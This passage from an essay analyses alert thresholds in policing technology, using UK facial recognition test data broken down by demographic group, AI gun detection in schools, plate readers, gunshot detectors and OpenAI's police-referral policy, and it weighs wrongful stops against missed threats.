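Replacing the tool or giving it better photographs is therefore the only way to reduce both wrongful stops and missed offenders in the group for which it works poorly. Until a police force can do that, it can restrict the tool to decisions in which a mistake would do very little harm to an innocent person.

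## A worked case: face searches of the British police database

British investigators with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop camera or a doorbell, can search for the face in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, buys the software from the company Cognitec. The software returns a candidate list of stored faces that score above a threshold, which is the same for every force. In autumn 2024 police chiefs raised the threshold, then put it back about a month later. A laboratory had already measured the error rates at several thresholds, so the tradeoff the chiefs faced can be worked out in some detail.

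### The laboratory test

The measurements come from *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a report by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The Home Office published it in December 2025. The test used pictures of 401 volunteers. Most came from agencies that supply actors and extras, and the rest were teenage police cadets. Each had posed in 2022 for a custody-style photograph and for less formal pictures, including selfies.

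The laboratory added the custody-style photographs to about 180,000 real ones from the Metropolitan Police, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the collection and 3,914 with it left out. In the second group, anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The true positive rate is measured on the first group, and the false positive rate is the share of searches in the second group that returned anyone.

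With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The threshold is for searches where the person is not in the database. Each cell below gives the true positive rate and then the false positive rate, in per cent.

| Person in the search image | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9 / 0.0 | 97.4 / 0.2 | 99.0 / 2.7 | 99.5 / 13.1 | 99.8 / 32.6 |
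| Asian women | 96.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 3.0 | 100 / 20.9 | 100 / 48.0 |
| Asian men | 99.0 / 0.0 | 99.6 / 0.4 | 99.6 / 5.3 | 100 / 15.8 | 100 / 38.6 |
| Black women | 90.1 / 0.0 | 98.0 / 1.2 | 99.4 / 9.9 | 99.5 / 38.5 | 99.7 / 71.6 |
| Black men | 83.0 / 0.0 | 95.3 / 0.0 | 98.9 / 0.4 | 99.5 / 6.2 | 99.9 / 26.8 |
| White women | 92.1 / 0.0 | 96.8 / 0.0 | 98.6 / 0.1 | 98.9 / 3.2 | 99.5 / 14.9 |
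| White men | 90.5 / 0.0 | 97.0 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 0.0 | 99.3 / 1.6 | 99.8 / 8.4 |

The false positive rate also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

### What a lower threshold buys

Suppose the police run 1,000 searches of each kind. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more of the right people and adds two false positives, which is hard to object to. Going from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 16 more and adds 25 false positives, or about 1.6 for each extra correct match. The next step, to 0.75, adds about 20 false positives for each extra correct match, and the step after that adds about 65.

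By the cost rule, the police should accept the step from 0.85 to 0.80 only if missing the right person is at least 1.6 times as bad as returning a wrong one. That average hides very different prices for different groups:

| Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 | Extra correct matches per 1,000 | Extra false positives per 1,000 | False positives per extra match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16 | 25 | 1.6 |
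| Asian women | 4 | 30 | about 7 |
| Asian men | 0 | 49 | no matches gained |
| Black women | 14 | 87 | about 6 |
| Black men | 36 | 4 | 0.1 |
| White women | 18 | 1 | 0.06 (very imprecise) |
| White men | 18 | 0 | none seen |

If a miss is twice as bad as a false positive, the lower threshold is right on average and for four of the seven rows, but wrong for Black women and for Asian people of both sexes. Its effect also differs by sex within an ethnic group. Black men gain more correct matches from the lower threshold than any other group, with almost no increase in false positives, while Black women have the largest increase in false positives.

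Some of these figures are imprecise. White women made up about a fifth of the volunteers, which means roughly 800 searches with no correct match to find, so a rate of 0.1 per cent is about one search. If that search had come out differently, the 0.06 would be zero. Black women's false positive rate at 0.80 has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, partly because all the pictures came from only 60 women. Even if every other number were exact, the price for them could be anywhere from about 3 to 10. The gap between the two groups is too big to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

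A false positive harms a different person, one whose custody photograph resembles the suspect. The laboratory found that most candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search image. So when the police search for a Black woman, the false matches are mostly other Black women whom officers have arrested at some point, whether or not a court convicted them.

The laboratory also worked out who would appear on the lists if the suspects had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. Asian and Black people are about 17 per cent of that mix, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 56 per cent of the top-ranked wrong candidates. The test collection held equal numbers from each group, unlike the real database, so the true share will be different.

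The table understates how many extra false matches come with each extra correct match in real searches, partly because I assumed equal numbers of searches for people who are in the database and people who aren't. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches by Scottish police, some of which were of a separate database of child abuse images. If only those 81 searches were for someone in the database, there were about 48 searches for people outside it for each search for someone in it, and the number of extra false matches per extra correct match rises from 1.6 to about 76. That is probably too high, since some of the failed searches may have been for people who were in the database but whose pictures were too poor to match.

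The second is size. The police database is about 100 times as big as the test collection, and a bigger collection contains more lookalikes. In an earlier test by the same laboratory, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) assumed that the false positive rate rises in proportion to the number of stored faces. On that assumption, the 0.2 per cent rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20 per cent. This is a crude estimate, because the rule works best for small rates and the real collection has a different mix of people. Even so, a false positive rate of zero in the test does not guarantee a rate of zero in use.

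At 0.90 the test found no false positives, but the software missed more people than at 0.85. It found 83 per cent of the Black men it should have found and 99 per cent of the Asian men, compared with 95.3 and 99.6 per cent at 0.85. The differences in false positives between groups at 0.85 were too small to be statistically significant. On the test images, 0.85 looks like the best of the five settings unless a miss is a good deal worse than a false positive.

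### The threshold that lasted a month

The Home Office received draft results in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Home Office, *Police*, 2026). Police chiefs heard about them that September, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The reporters had seen documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the differences between groups were much smaller.

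Forces complained, and the council reversed the order the following month. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that meant more than 10,000 fewer possible matches. According to the documents, the change reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces said that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

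The seriousness of that loss depends on how many of the vanished results were right. A count of possible matches doesn't show this, because it includes right and wrong names alike, but the laboratory's figures allow a rough check. At every threshold up to 0.90, the software found at least 92 per cent of the people who were in the collection. Suppose it did as well with police images, and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90. Then, if only 14 per cent of searches returned anyone, at most about 15 per cent had a right answer to find. Before the change, 56 in every 100 searches returned someone, so at least 41 of those 56, or nearly three quarters, must have returned only strangers.

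The test pictures were sharp, though, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while investigators often have a blurred still from a camera near a ceiling. A blurred picture of the right man might score 0.75 instead of 0.95, and if so, the higher threshold would have rejected thousands of real matches. The forces may have been right about this. Finding out would have required running the original images from solved cases at both settings and counting how often the right person dropped out of the results. The reported documents don't describe such a check, which seems like the obvious thing to do before choosing either setting.

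Pete Fussey, a professor who had independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also pointed out that wrong matches waste police time. I don't think "convenience" is quite fair, since it included catching some offenders. But his criticism fits the forces' argument, which was about the number of leads rather than the number of offenders found.

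The best defence of the lower threshold is that a name on a candidate list does no harm if somebody checks it properly. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer looks again, and both are supposed to treat a match as a lead that needs other evidence. If those checks caught every error, 25 more false positives per 1,000 searches would take a few hours of staff time, and a low threshold would be sensible even for the groups with the highest false positive rates. This defence depends on the checks, and the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches, according to CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software.

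By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. POST notes that the technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man two months later. Nobody knows how many people officers have questioned because of a wrong match.

### Who set the figure, and who knew

A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the council. The Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds, according to a second ministerial answer also titled *Police* (Home Office, 2026). The answer describes the choice as a balance between fairness and the need to find true matches, but gives no number for either.

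Wilding and Boffey asked the Home Office and the council which threshold was in use, and both refused to say. But the Home Office's summary of the test narrows it down. It says that at the operational setting the software returns the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where that person is in the collection. In the laboratory's table, that is true only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. At 0.80, 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women who weren't in the collection returned a false match, and at 0.75, 38.5 per cent did. The summary also says that the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", but the police use the operational setting every day.

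There is also slight evidence that the higher threshold hasn't returned. CaraComp reports, from the inspectorate's findings, that 74 per cent of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 produced at least one possible match, well above the 56 per cent from before the change. The two counts may not cover the same searches, though.

Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the public saw it in December, 21 months after the Home Office received the draft. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the problem only about a week before publication. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The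 government has since announced an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026).

Police may have good reasons to keep some details of a system confidential, but it's hard to see how a suspect could use this number, since he can't adjust his face to get a particular score. People with custody photographs have an obvious interest in knowing how easily the software will return their names.

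### The replacement software

Every setting discussed so far lies on the same error tradeoff curve, but the Home Office could also move to a better curve. Upgrading the software was apparently a cheap first step. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias.

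The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the test with the same volunteers and pictures. Idemia's scores run into the thousands, so they can't be compared with Cognitec's. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051. Any threshold between those two scores found every volunteer in every group and returned no strangers. With a gap like that, there is no tradeoff between the two errors, so the choice of threshold doesn't depend on how much worse one is than the other.

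Outside the gap the differences return, but they are smaller than with the old software. At a threshold of 2,212, the new software had a false positive rate of 2 per cent overall, 3.8 per cent for Black women and 1.1 per cent for White women. The old software at 0.80 had a similar overall rate of 2.7 per cent, but the rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.1 per cent for White women. At a stricter threshold of 7,727, the new software found 90.2 per cent of Black women and 98.3 per cent of Asian men.

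I expect the gap to close in real use. Blurred images will lower the scores of correct matches, and a database of 19 million faces will contain closer lookalikes than a collection of 180,000. Somebody will then have to choose a threshold again, probably with better options than before. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence and the police can later change them nationally as a matter of operational policy. The 2024 reversal was a change of that kind. In March 2026 the minister said operational testing would take place in the coming months.

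### Live cameras in the street

Live cameras compare faces with a much shorter list, and a false positive takes effect sooner because an officer may be standing a few metres away.

Mansfield's test in the summer of 2022 used volunteers who walked past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later replayed the video against test watchlists. The software, made by the Japanese company NEC, has a default threshold of 0.60. The false alert figures below are Mansfield's estimates for a watchlist of 10,000 people.

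| Threshold | Volunteers on the watchlist found | False alerts per million passers-by | Volunteers wrongly matched (Black / Asian / White) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | under 40 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 40 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 140 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 270 | 11 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 650 | 22 / 8 / 3 |

(The last column comes from a far larger watchlist of 178,000, which the laboratory used to produce enough errors to study.)

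In a crowd of a million that includes 100 wanted people, lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 would find nine more of them and add about 510 false alerts, or 57 for each extra person found. Black volunteers accounted for 29 per cent of the walks past the cameras but 22 of the 33 people wrongly matched at 0.56. Mansfield found that the imbalance was statistically significant at 0.58 and 0.56 but not at 0.60 or above, and recommended 0.60 or higher where possible. The test produced so few errors at 0.60 that it could hardly have detected a difference there, so the recommended threshold makes false alerts rare but has not been shown to spread them fairly.

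Crowding affected the miss rate as much as differences between the volunteers did. The software found 91 per cent of listed volunteers when the street was quieter but 85 per cent when it was crowded, apparently because taller people blocked the camera's view of shorter ones.

The Metropolitan Police have had fewer false alerts than the test predicted. Ten of their 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false, which is about three false alerts per million faces. Mansfield's estimate implies 140 per million at the threshold of 0.6 that POST reports. The result looks more like the test's figures for 0.64, the force's minimum threshold in early 2026. A different mix of passers-by or a shorter watchlist could also explain some of the difference.

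The force said the imbalance, eight Black people among those ten, was statistically insignificant. Whether it was depends on the share of passers-by who were Black. If 30 per cent were, a system that made errors evenly would flag eight or more Black people out of ten about once in 600 tries. If half were, it would do so about once in 18. So chance is not a very convincing explanation, though we can't tell from ten cases whether the cause is the software, the watchlist or the choice of streets. A watchlist with many Black people on it would produce more false alerts against Black passers-by even if the software treated everyone alike.

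When Mansfield's results came out, Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, said the force now understood how to make performance equal across race and gender. Madeleine Stone of the campaign group Big Brother Watch replied that forces with a record of racism shouldn't use technology that is fair only at certain settings, as Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* reports. The database reversal the next year strengthens her argument, because a safe setting protects people only while the police keep using it.

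Police also have more incentive to avoid errors on the street than in database searches. On the street, a false alert immediately takes up an officer's time, and the person stopped knows about it. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife crime activist who is suing the Metropolitan Police over a false live match, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. In a database search, an operator dismisses a wrong face in seconds and the person pictured never finds out, so a low threshold seems to have no downside.

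Other forces use different live facial recognition systems. Science & Technology in Policing reports that Corsight's Apollo 4 software showed no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. Essex Police paused their live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (March 2026). The regulator was still working with the force on those problems when the report was published.

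## Alerts that bring armed police, and a threshold for each step of force

An officer responding to a live face match can usually begin by asking a question, but officers responding to a gun alert may arrive with their guns drawn. That happened on 20 October 2025 to Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and his friends waited for a ride home from football practice. Software that searches the school's camera footage for firearms had flagged something in his hand.

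The software comes from Omnilert, a company whose staff check alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the school (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert came at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police liaison had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen and three friends sued in November 2026, alleging that officers pointed guns at them, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

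The alert was strong enough evidence to justify opening a video clip, which resolved the matter within two minutes, but nowhere near strong enough to justify police drawing their guns.

### Comparing each step with the one below it

The basic rule weighs acting against doing nothing, but officers sent to a school can do several things. The table gives invented harms for three of them, in arbitrary units:

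| What officers do | Harm if there is no threat | Harm if the person is about to shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 0 | 1,000 |
| Watch from cover, then talk to him | 2 | 300 |
| Point guns at him and handcuff him | 60 | 200 |

Talking to him rather than leaving him alone adds 2 units of harm if he is harmless and prevents 700 if he isn't, so the threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 700), or about 0.3 per cent. Pointing guns rather than talking adds 58 units if he is harmless and prevents another 100 if he isn't, so the threshold is 58 ÷ (58 + 100), or about 37 per cent.

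Comparing drawn guns with doing nothing gives a much lower threshold, 60 ÷ (60 + 800), or 7 per cent. People tend to make this comparison when they defend an armed response by asking what would have happened if the threat had been real. At a probability of 10 per cent, drawn guns do less harm than ignoring the alert, but talking does less harm than either.

The 37 per cent threshold for drawn guns depends on how well the milder step works. If talking to a real attacker left 500 units of harm instead of 300, the threshold would fall to 16 per cent. A police force that trains officers to approach from cover can therefore set a higher threshold for pointing weapons. The threshold applies to the probability of an imminent attack, which is lower than the probability that the object is a gun, because some people carry guns lawfully and some students carry replicas.

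### Reasonable suspicion, probable cause and reasonable doubt

American law already asks for more evidence before harsher actions. An officer needs reasonable suspicion of a crime to stop someone briefly, and reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous to pat him down. An arrest requires probable cause, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts define all of these in words. In 1982 the law professor C.M.A. McCauliff published a survey that asked federal judges to put percentages on them. The averages, rounded, can be turned into cost ratios with the basic rule:

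| Standard | What it permits | Judges' average | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop | about 30% | 0.4 |
| Probable cause | An arrest | about 45% | 0.8 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A conviction | about 90% | 9 |

By these figures, a wrongful arrest is slightly less bad than a missed offender. Compared with the thresholds derived from the surveys on jail and crime, the judges' thresholds are stricter for a brief stop and more lenient for an arrest that leads to a day or more in jail.

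US law also has no named standard of evidence for using force. Since *Graham v. Connor* (1989), courts have asked whether an officer's use of force was reasonable, given the seriousness of the crime, the immediacy of the threat and whether the person resisted or fled. An officer may have enough evidence to stop a teenager but too little to justify pointing a gun at him.

The US Supreme Court has refused to put numbers on these thresholds. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), another case from Baltimore County, police found cocaine in a car with three men in it and arrested all three when none would say whose it was. The Court upheld the arrest and said that probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". If exactly one of the men had owned the drugs, the average probability across the three would have been a third, well below the judges' 45 per cent. The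 Court avoided that calculation by reasoning that the three were probably acting together.

The law professor Orin Kerr defends the refusal in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause* (2012). He argues that a judge who reads a warrant application sees only the facts the police chose to include. An experienced judge senses what is missing and discounts the application, but a judge working with percentages would anchor on the facts that came with a number and neglect the rest. Kenwood gives this worry some support. According to the students' lawsuit, the software put the probability of a firearm at 90 per cent. That figure could not include the most important fact about the alert by 7:06, which was that three people had looked at it and found nothing.

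Kerr's argument is good for a judge weighing an informant's story but weaker for a detector, because the police can count how its past alerts turned out. A court can keep its verbal standard and still ask how often similar alerts have been right.

The danger of guns does not excuse police from asking whether a report is reliable. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one. The Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful because nothing showed that the caller was reliable, and it declined to make an exception for firearms. Unlike with an anonymous call, officers can check a camera alert by looking at the image themselves, which is a strong reason to expect them to do so.

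### Looking again before going further

Kaplow's *Multistage Adjudication* (2013) extends the analysis of thresholds to decisions made in stages. At each stage before the last, the decision-maker can end the case or gather more information, and in principle could also impose a penalty at once. Kaplow argues that the decision to continue should weigh how much the next stage would reveal against its expense and the burden it would put on innocent people, whereas courts usually ask how strong the case looks so far. Another stage can therefore be justified in a weak case if it is inexpensive and informative, but may not be in a fairly strong case if it is expensive and would reveal little.

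For police alerts, this means that an officer should sometimes check again even when the evidence already passes the threshold for force. Suppose an alert is 90 per cent likely to be right, far above the 37 per cent threshold in the invented example. Force would still cause 58 units of needless harm in one case in ten, so a ten-second check that catches nearly all those mistakes would prevent almost six units of harm per alert on average. The check is worth doing unless the delay is dangerous.

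Automatic plate readers show what happens when officers skip the check. These cameras photograph passing number plates and compare them with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. One night in 2009, a reader in San Francisco misread the 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7 and matched her burgundy Lexus to a stolen grey truck. Several officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her on her knees before anyone compared the plates. In 2014 a federal appeals court let her lawsuit proceed, holding that a jury could find both the stop and the force unjustified.

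In Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020, the plate reader read the number correctly, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle with Montana plates. Officers stopped an SUV with Colorado plates carrying Brittney Gilliam and four girls aged six to 17. They made the family lie face down in a car park at gunpoint and handcuffed some of the children. The city later agreed to pay $1.9 million. In both cases the difference between the vehicles was visible from the street. Comparing the make and model with the alert is about as quick and informative as a check can be, and it doesn't make police miss stolen cars.

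A correct match would not have justified much more, as with the face matches that led to no arrest. A car on a stolen list may be back with its owner, and a passenger may not know that the car is stolen. The alert is about a car, but the officers are about to act against the people in it.

### A school system with very few false alarms

Guns appear on school cameras so rarely that even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. A hypothetical school system has 7,000 cameras running on 180 school days, or 1.26 million camera-days a year. In this example, a gun comes into view five times a year, and the software flags four of the five guns. A human reviewer checks every alert and passes on 95 per cent of the real guns and 5 per cent of the false alarms.

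| False alarms per camera-day | False alerts a year | Precision of the software | False alerts after review | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126 | 3% | 6.3 | 38% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13 | 24% | 0.6 | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.3 | 76% | 0.06 | 98% |

In the first row, each camera raises a false alarm only about once in 55 school years, yet 97 of every 100 alerts are wrong. If a gun came into view once a year instead of five times, precision would fall to 0.6 per cent before review and 11 per cent after it. Having a reviewer helps more than modestly improving the software would, as long as the reviewer's mistakes differ from the software's. Someone looking at the same blurred frame, with a box drawn around the suspicious object, may well make the same mistake as the software.

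The figures from Baltimore County look similar to the top row or worse. Maryland's inspector general for education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required notifying the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 initial flags would reach the schools, and fewer than four would require notifying the police.

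The students' lawsuit describes this as a false positive rate above 99 per cent. Matthews points out that the finding was narrower, because some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But the narrower figure is what matters when deciding whether to send officers. If a 90 per cent score from the software had meant a 90 per cent chance that police were needed, at most one in 90 forwarded alerts could have scored that high.

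Having several people review an alert is safer only if all of them must approve it. At Kenwood, 15 people received the alert, ten of them from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. Most got it for information only, yet any of them could set off a response. If each recipient mistakenly passed on one cancelled alert in 10,000, at least one of the 15 would do so about once in every 670 cancelled alerts, and the district has received thousands of alerts. The inspector general recommended that the schools reconsider how many people get the alerts.

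A milder response would also have made the error less harmful. At nearby Parkville High School, also in 2025, staff moved students after another AI gun alert while police searched and found no threat (AI Incident Database, *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High*, 2025). That frightened people and interrupted their day, but Allen was harmed much more. He is in therapy, and his grandfather told the Banner that he avoids the benches where police detained him.

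Omnilert faces the opposite complaint in Nashville, Tennessee. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School. A student injured in the attack alleges that the company's software was running but missed the handgun, and that the company had failed to explain how much detection depends on lighting, distance and camera placement. Moving the alert threshold could reduce one kind of error, false alarms or missed guns, only by increasing the other, and no threshold would have helped in Nashville if the cameras couldn't see the gun. The Baltimore students want a court to bar the system until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*. Those procedures would not cause more misses like the one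 alleged in Nashville.

### Why gunshot detectors are 97 per cent or 9 per cent accurate

Gunshot detectors use microphones around a neighbourhood to pick up loud bangs and estimate where they came from. The best known is ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, whose staff listen to the recordings before alerting the police. Published figures for its accuracy are far apart:

| Figure | What it counts |
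|---|---|
| 97% | The maker's accuracy across its customers |
| 13% | New York alerts that police confirmed as shootings |
| 9.1% | Chicago alerts after which police recorded evidence of a gun crime |

Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) compares the maker's 97 per cent figure with the Chicago finding. The maker's figure relies on police customers to report mistakes, so an alert counts as correct if officers find nothing and don't report an error. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on precision than an estimate of it.

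The Chicago figure errs in the other direction. *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes mentioned evidence of a gun crime. That is 9.1 per cent of all alerts, or 10.9 per cent of those with a recorded outcome. By either measure, a real gunshot counts as a failure if the shooter drove off and officers found no cartridge cases.

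New York's audit found that of 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and couldn't classify the other 771. The precision for that month could therefore be anywhere from 13 to 95 per cent. Officers confirmed 20 per cent of alerts in the audit's best month, Smart Cities Dive reports, and the company replied that the city was using the wrong metrics.

The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about drug-sniffing dogs in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). It held that controlled tests are a better guide to a dog's reliability than its record on the street, because a dog that alerts to a car with no drugs in it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. A gunshot detector could be tested in a similar way, by setting off real shots and fireworks at known places and times and counting what it reports. This would also measure the shots it misses, which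 can't be counted from either city's records.

Even an accurate gunfire alert would not tell an officer whom to stop. Suppose 97 per cent of alerts really are gunfire, the shooter is still nearby one time in five when the police arrive, and five people are on the street. The chance that any one of them fired is then 0.97 × 0.2 ÷ 5, or about 4 per cent. That might justify talking to them, but it is far below the judges' 30 per cent threshold for a stop. Chicago's inspector general linked 1,056 of the alerts, about 2 per cent, to a documented stop, and also found that some officers had cited how often alerts occurred in an area as part of their reason for stopping someone. False alarms in a neighbourhood would in this way lower the evidence police need against everyone who lives there.

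Contracts can also lower the threshold. The performance targets in New York's contract focused on avoiding misses. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* says that this gave the company a significant incentive to over-report, since it paid no penalty for false alerts. Under the basic rule, having no penalty for false alerts implies a threshold of zero. The company's human reviewers kept the actual threshold higher, but the city had given them little reason to be strict. Officers spent hundreds of hours a month on alerts that nobody confirmed.

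Cities are still buying gunshot detection systems without settling whether they work. Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract in December 2026, although Buchanan (2026) notes in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that little data shows the technology is effective. Chicago dropped ShotSpotter in 2024 and is now revising a plan to test gunshot detection again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

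### When an AI company decides whether to call the police

Companies that run chatbots face the same kind of threshold problem, but they have no officer who can look at the person before they decide what to do. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account for descriptions of gun violence. Human reviewers banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

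OpenAI had considered referring the account to the Canadian police. About a dozen employees reviewed it and some wanted to alert the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by a law firm that represents plaintiffs. OpenAI's rule for referrals required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In its defence, the company said too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. It told the police about the account only after the attack, and then discovered that the attacker had opened a second one.

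The shooting was only part of the reason OpenAI lowered its referral threshold. O'Leary (2026), a vice president of the company, wrote to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack that the referral criteria had become more flexible, to allow for users who pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it now, but dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", before the attack. After the shooting, the company also promised to keep strengthening the criteria, review its automated thresholds and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

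If the looser criteria were already in force by early February, the company could have used them to review accounts it had recently banned. This would have taken little effort and covered a small group of people who had already crossed one threshold. The letter doesn't mention such a review.

OpenAI says it made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, more than two a day, but it gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). It also gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Outsiders can't judge whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing what the police found. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

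The right threshold depends on how many other accounts looked the same in June 2025, so one terrible miss can't settle it. Suppose there were 1,000, and only this one led to a killing. Referring them all would have meant 999 police visits to people who were not going to attack anyone. If a visit has a one in ten chance of preventing an attack like this, the 1,000 visits save 0.8 lives on average. That is worthwhile if a visit means two officers talking to someone at the door. But if armed officers break the door down, and one raid in 1,000 kills somebody, the visits kill more people than they save.

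OpenAI can't control what the police do with a referral, which is a reason for some caution, but it does control several milder steps. The company says ChatGPT will be more guarded with information that could be misused when recent chats show warning signs of violence. It is also working to apply stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, even without such signs. A very low threshold is sensible here, since a teenager who is wrongly refused details about a weapon loses little. The June 2025 account met the threshold for a ban, but a ban doesn't get a dangerous person help or warn anyone else.

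### What an alert should tell the officer

By the time the patrol reached Kenwood, a possible object in a video frame had become a report of a person with a weapon. Each person who passed the message on made it sound more certain, though none of them lied. The principal had opened the alert on a phone and zoomed in on the picture, and the inspector general found that zooming in could make someone overlook the cancellation message.

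An alert is harder to exaggerate if it states what the sensor detected and leaves out conclusions about people, for example "possible gun-shaped object, camera 14" instead of "armed suspect". It should include the image or recording, and for a vehicle the plate, state, make and colour, so that the officer can quickly check the alert. It should also name whoever has reviewed it and give their decision. A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the original, including the dispatcher, and should replace the first message instead of appearing below it.

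The similarity or confidence score is best left out of an alert unless someone has calibrated it. A count of past results, such as "Of the last 500 alerts like this, four needed police," is easier to understand. This number might make officers relax, which would be dangerous when an alert is real. But they will learn from experience that most alerts are false anyway, and a stated figure at least stops each officer from guessing a different one.

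An officer driving to a school has no time to compare probabilities with thresholds. The police force can do that beforehand and attach an instruction to the alert. If nobody has reviewed the alert, the instruction might be to go to the area, observe and keep weapons holstered unless officers see a threat themselves. If a trained reviewer has confirmed it, or a witness has independently reported the same threat, the instruction might allow more force. Officers could still react to what they see, but those told to check would be less likely to mistake a student's bag of crisps for a weapon.

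## What eyewitness research shows about errors of identification

An officer who checks a face recognition alert has to judge whether two pictures show the same person, and often can't tell straight away whether he was right. Witnesses to a crime make a similar judgement when the police show them a lineup, except that they compare the faces with a memory. Psychologists have staged crimes since the 1970s to measure how often witnesses get it wrong, so much more is known about witnesses' errors than about officers' errors in checking alerts.

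### The witness as a detector

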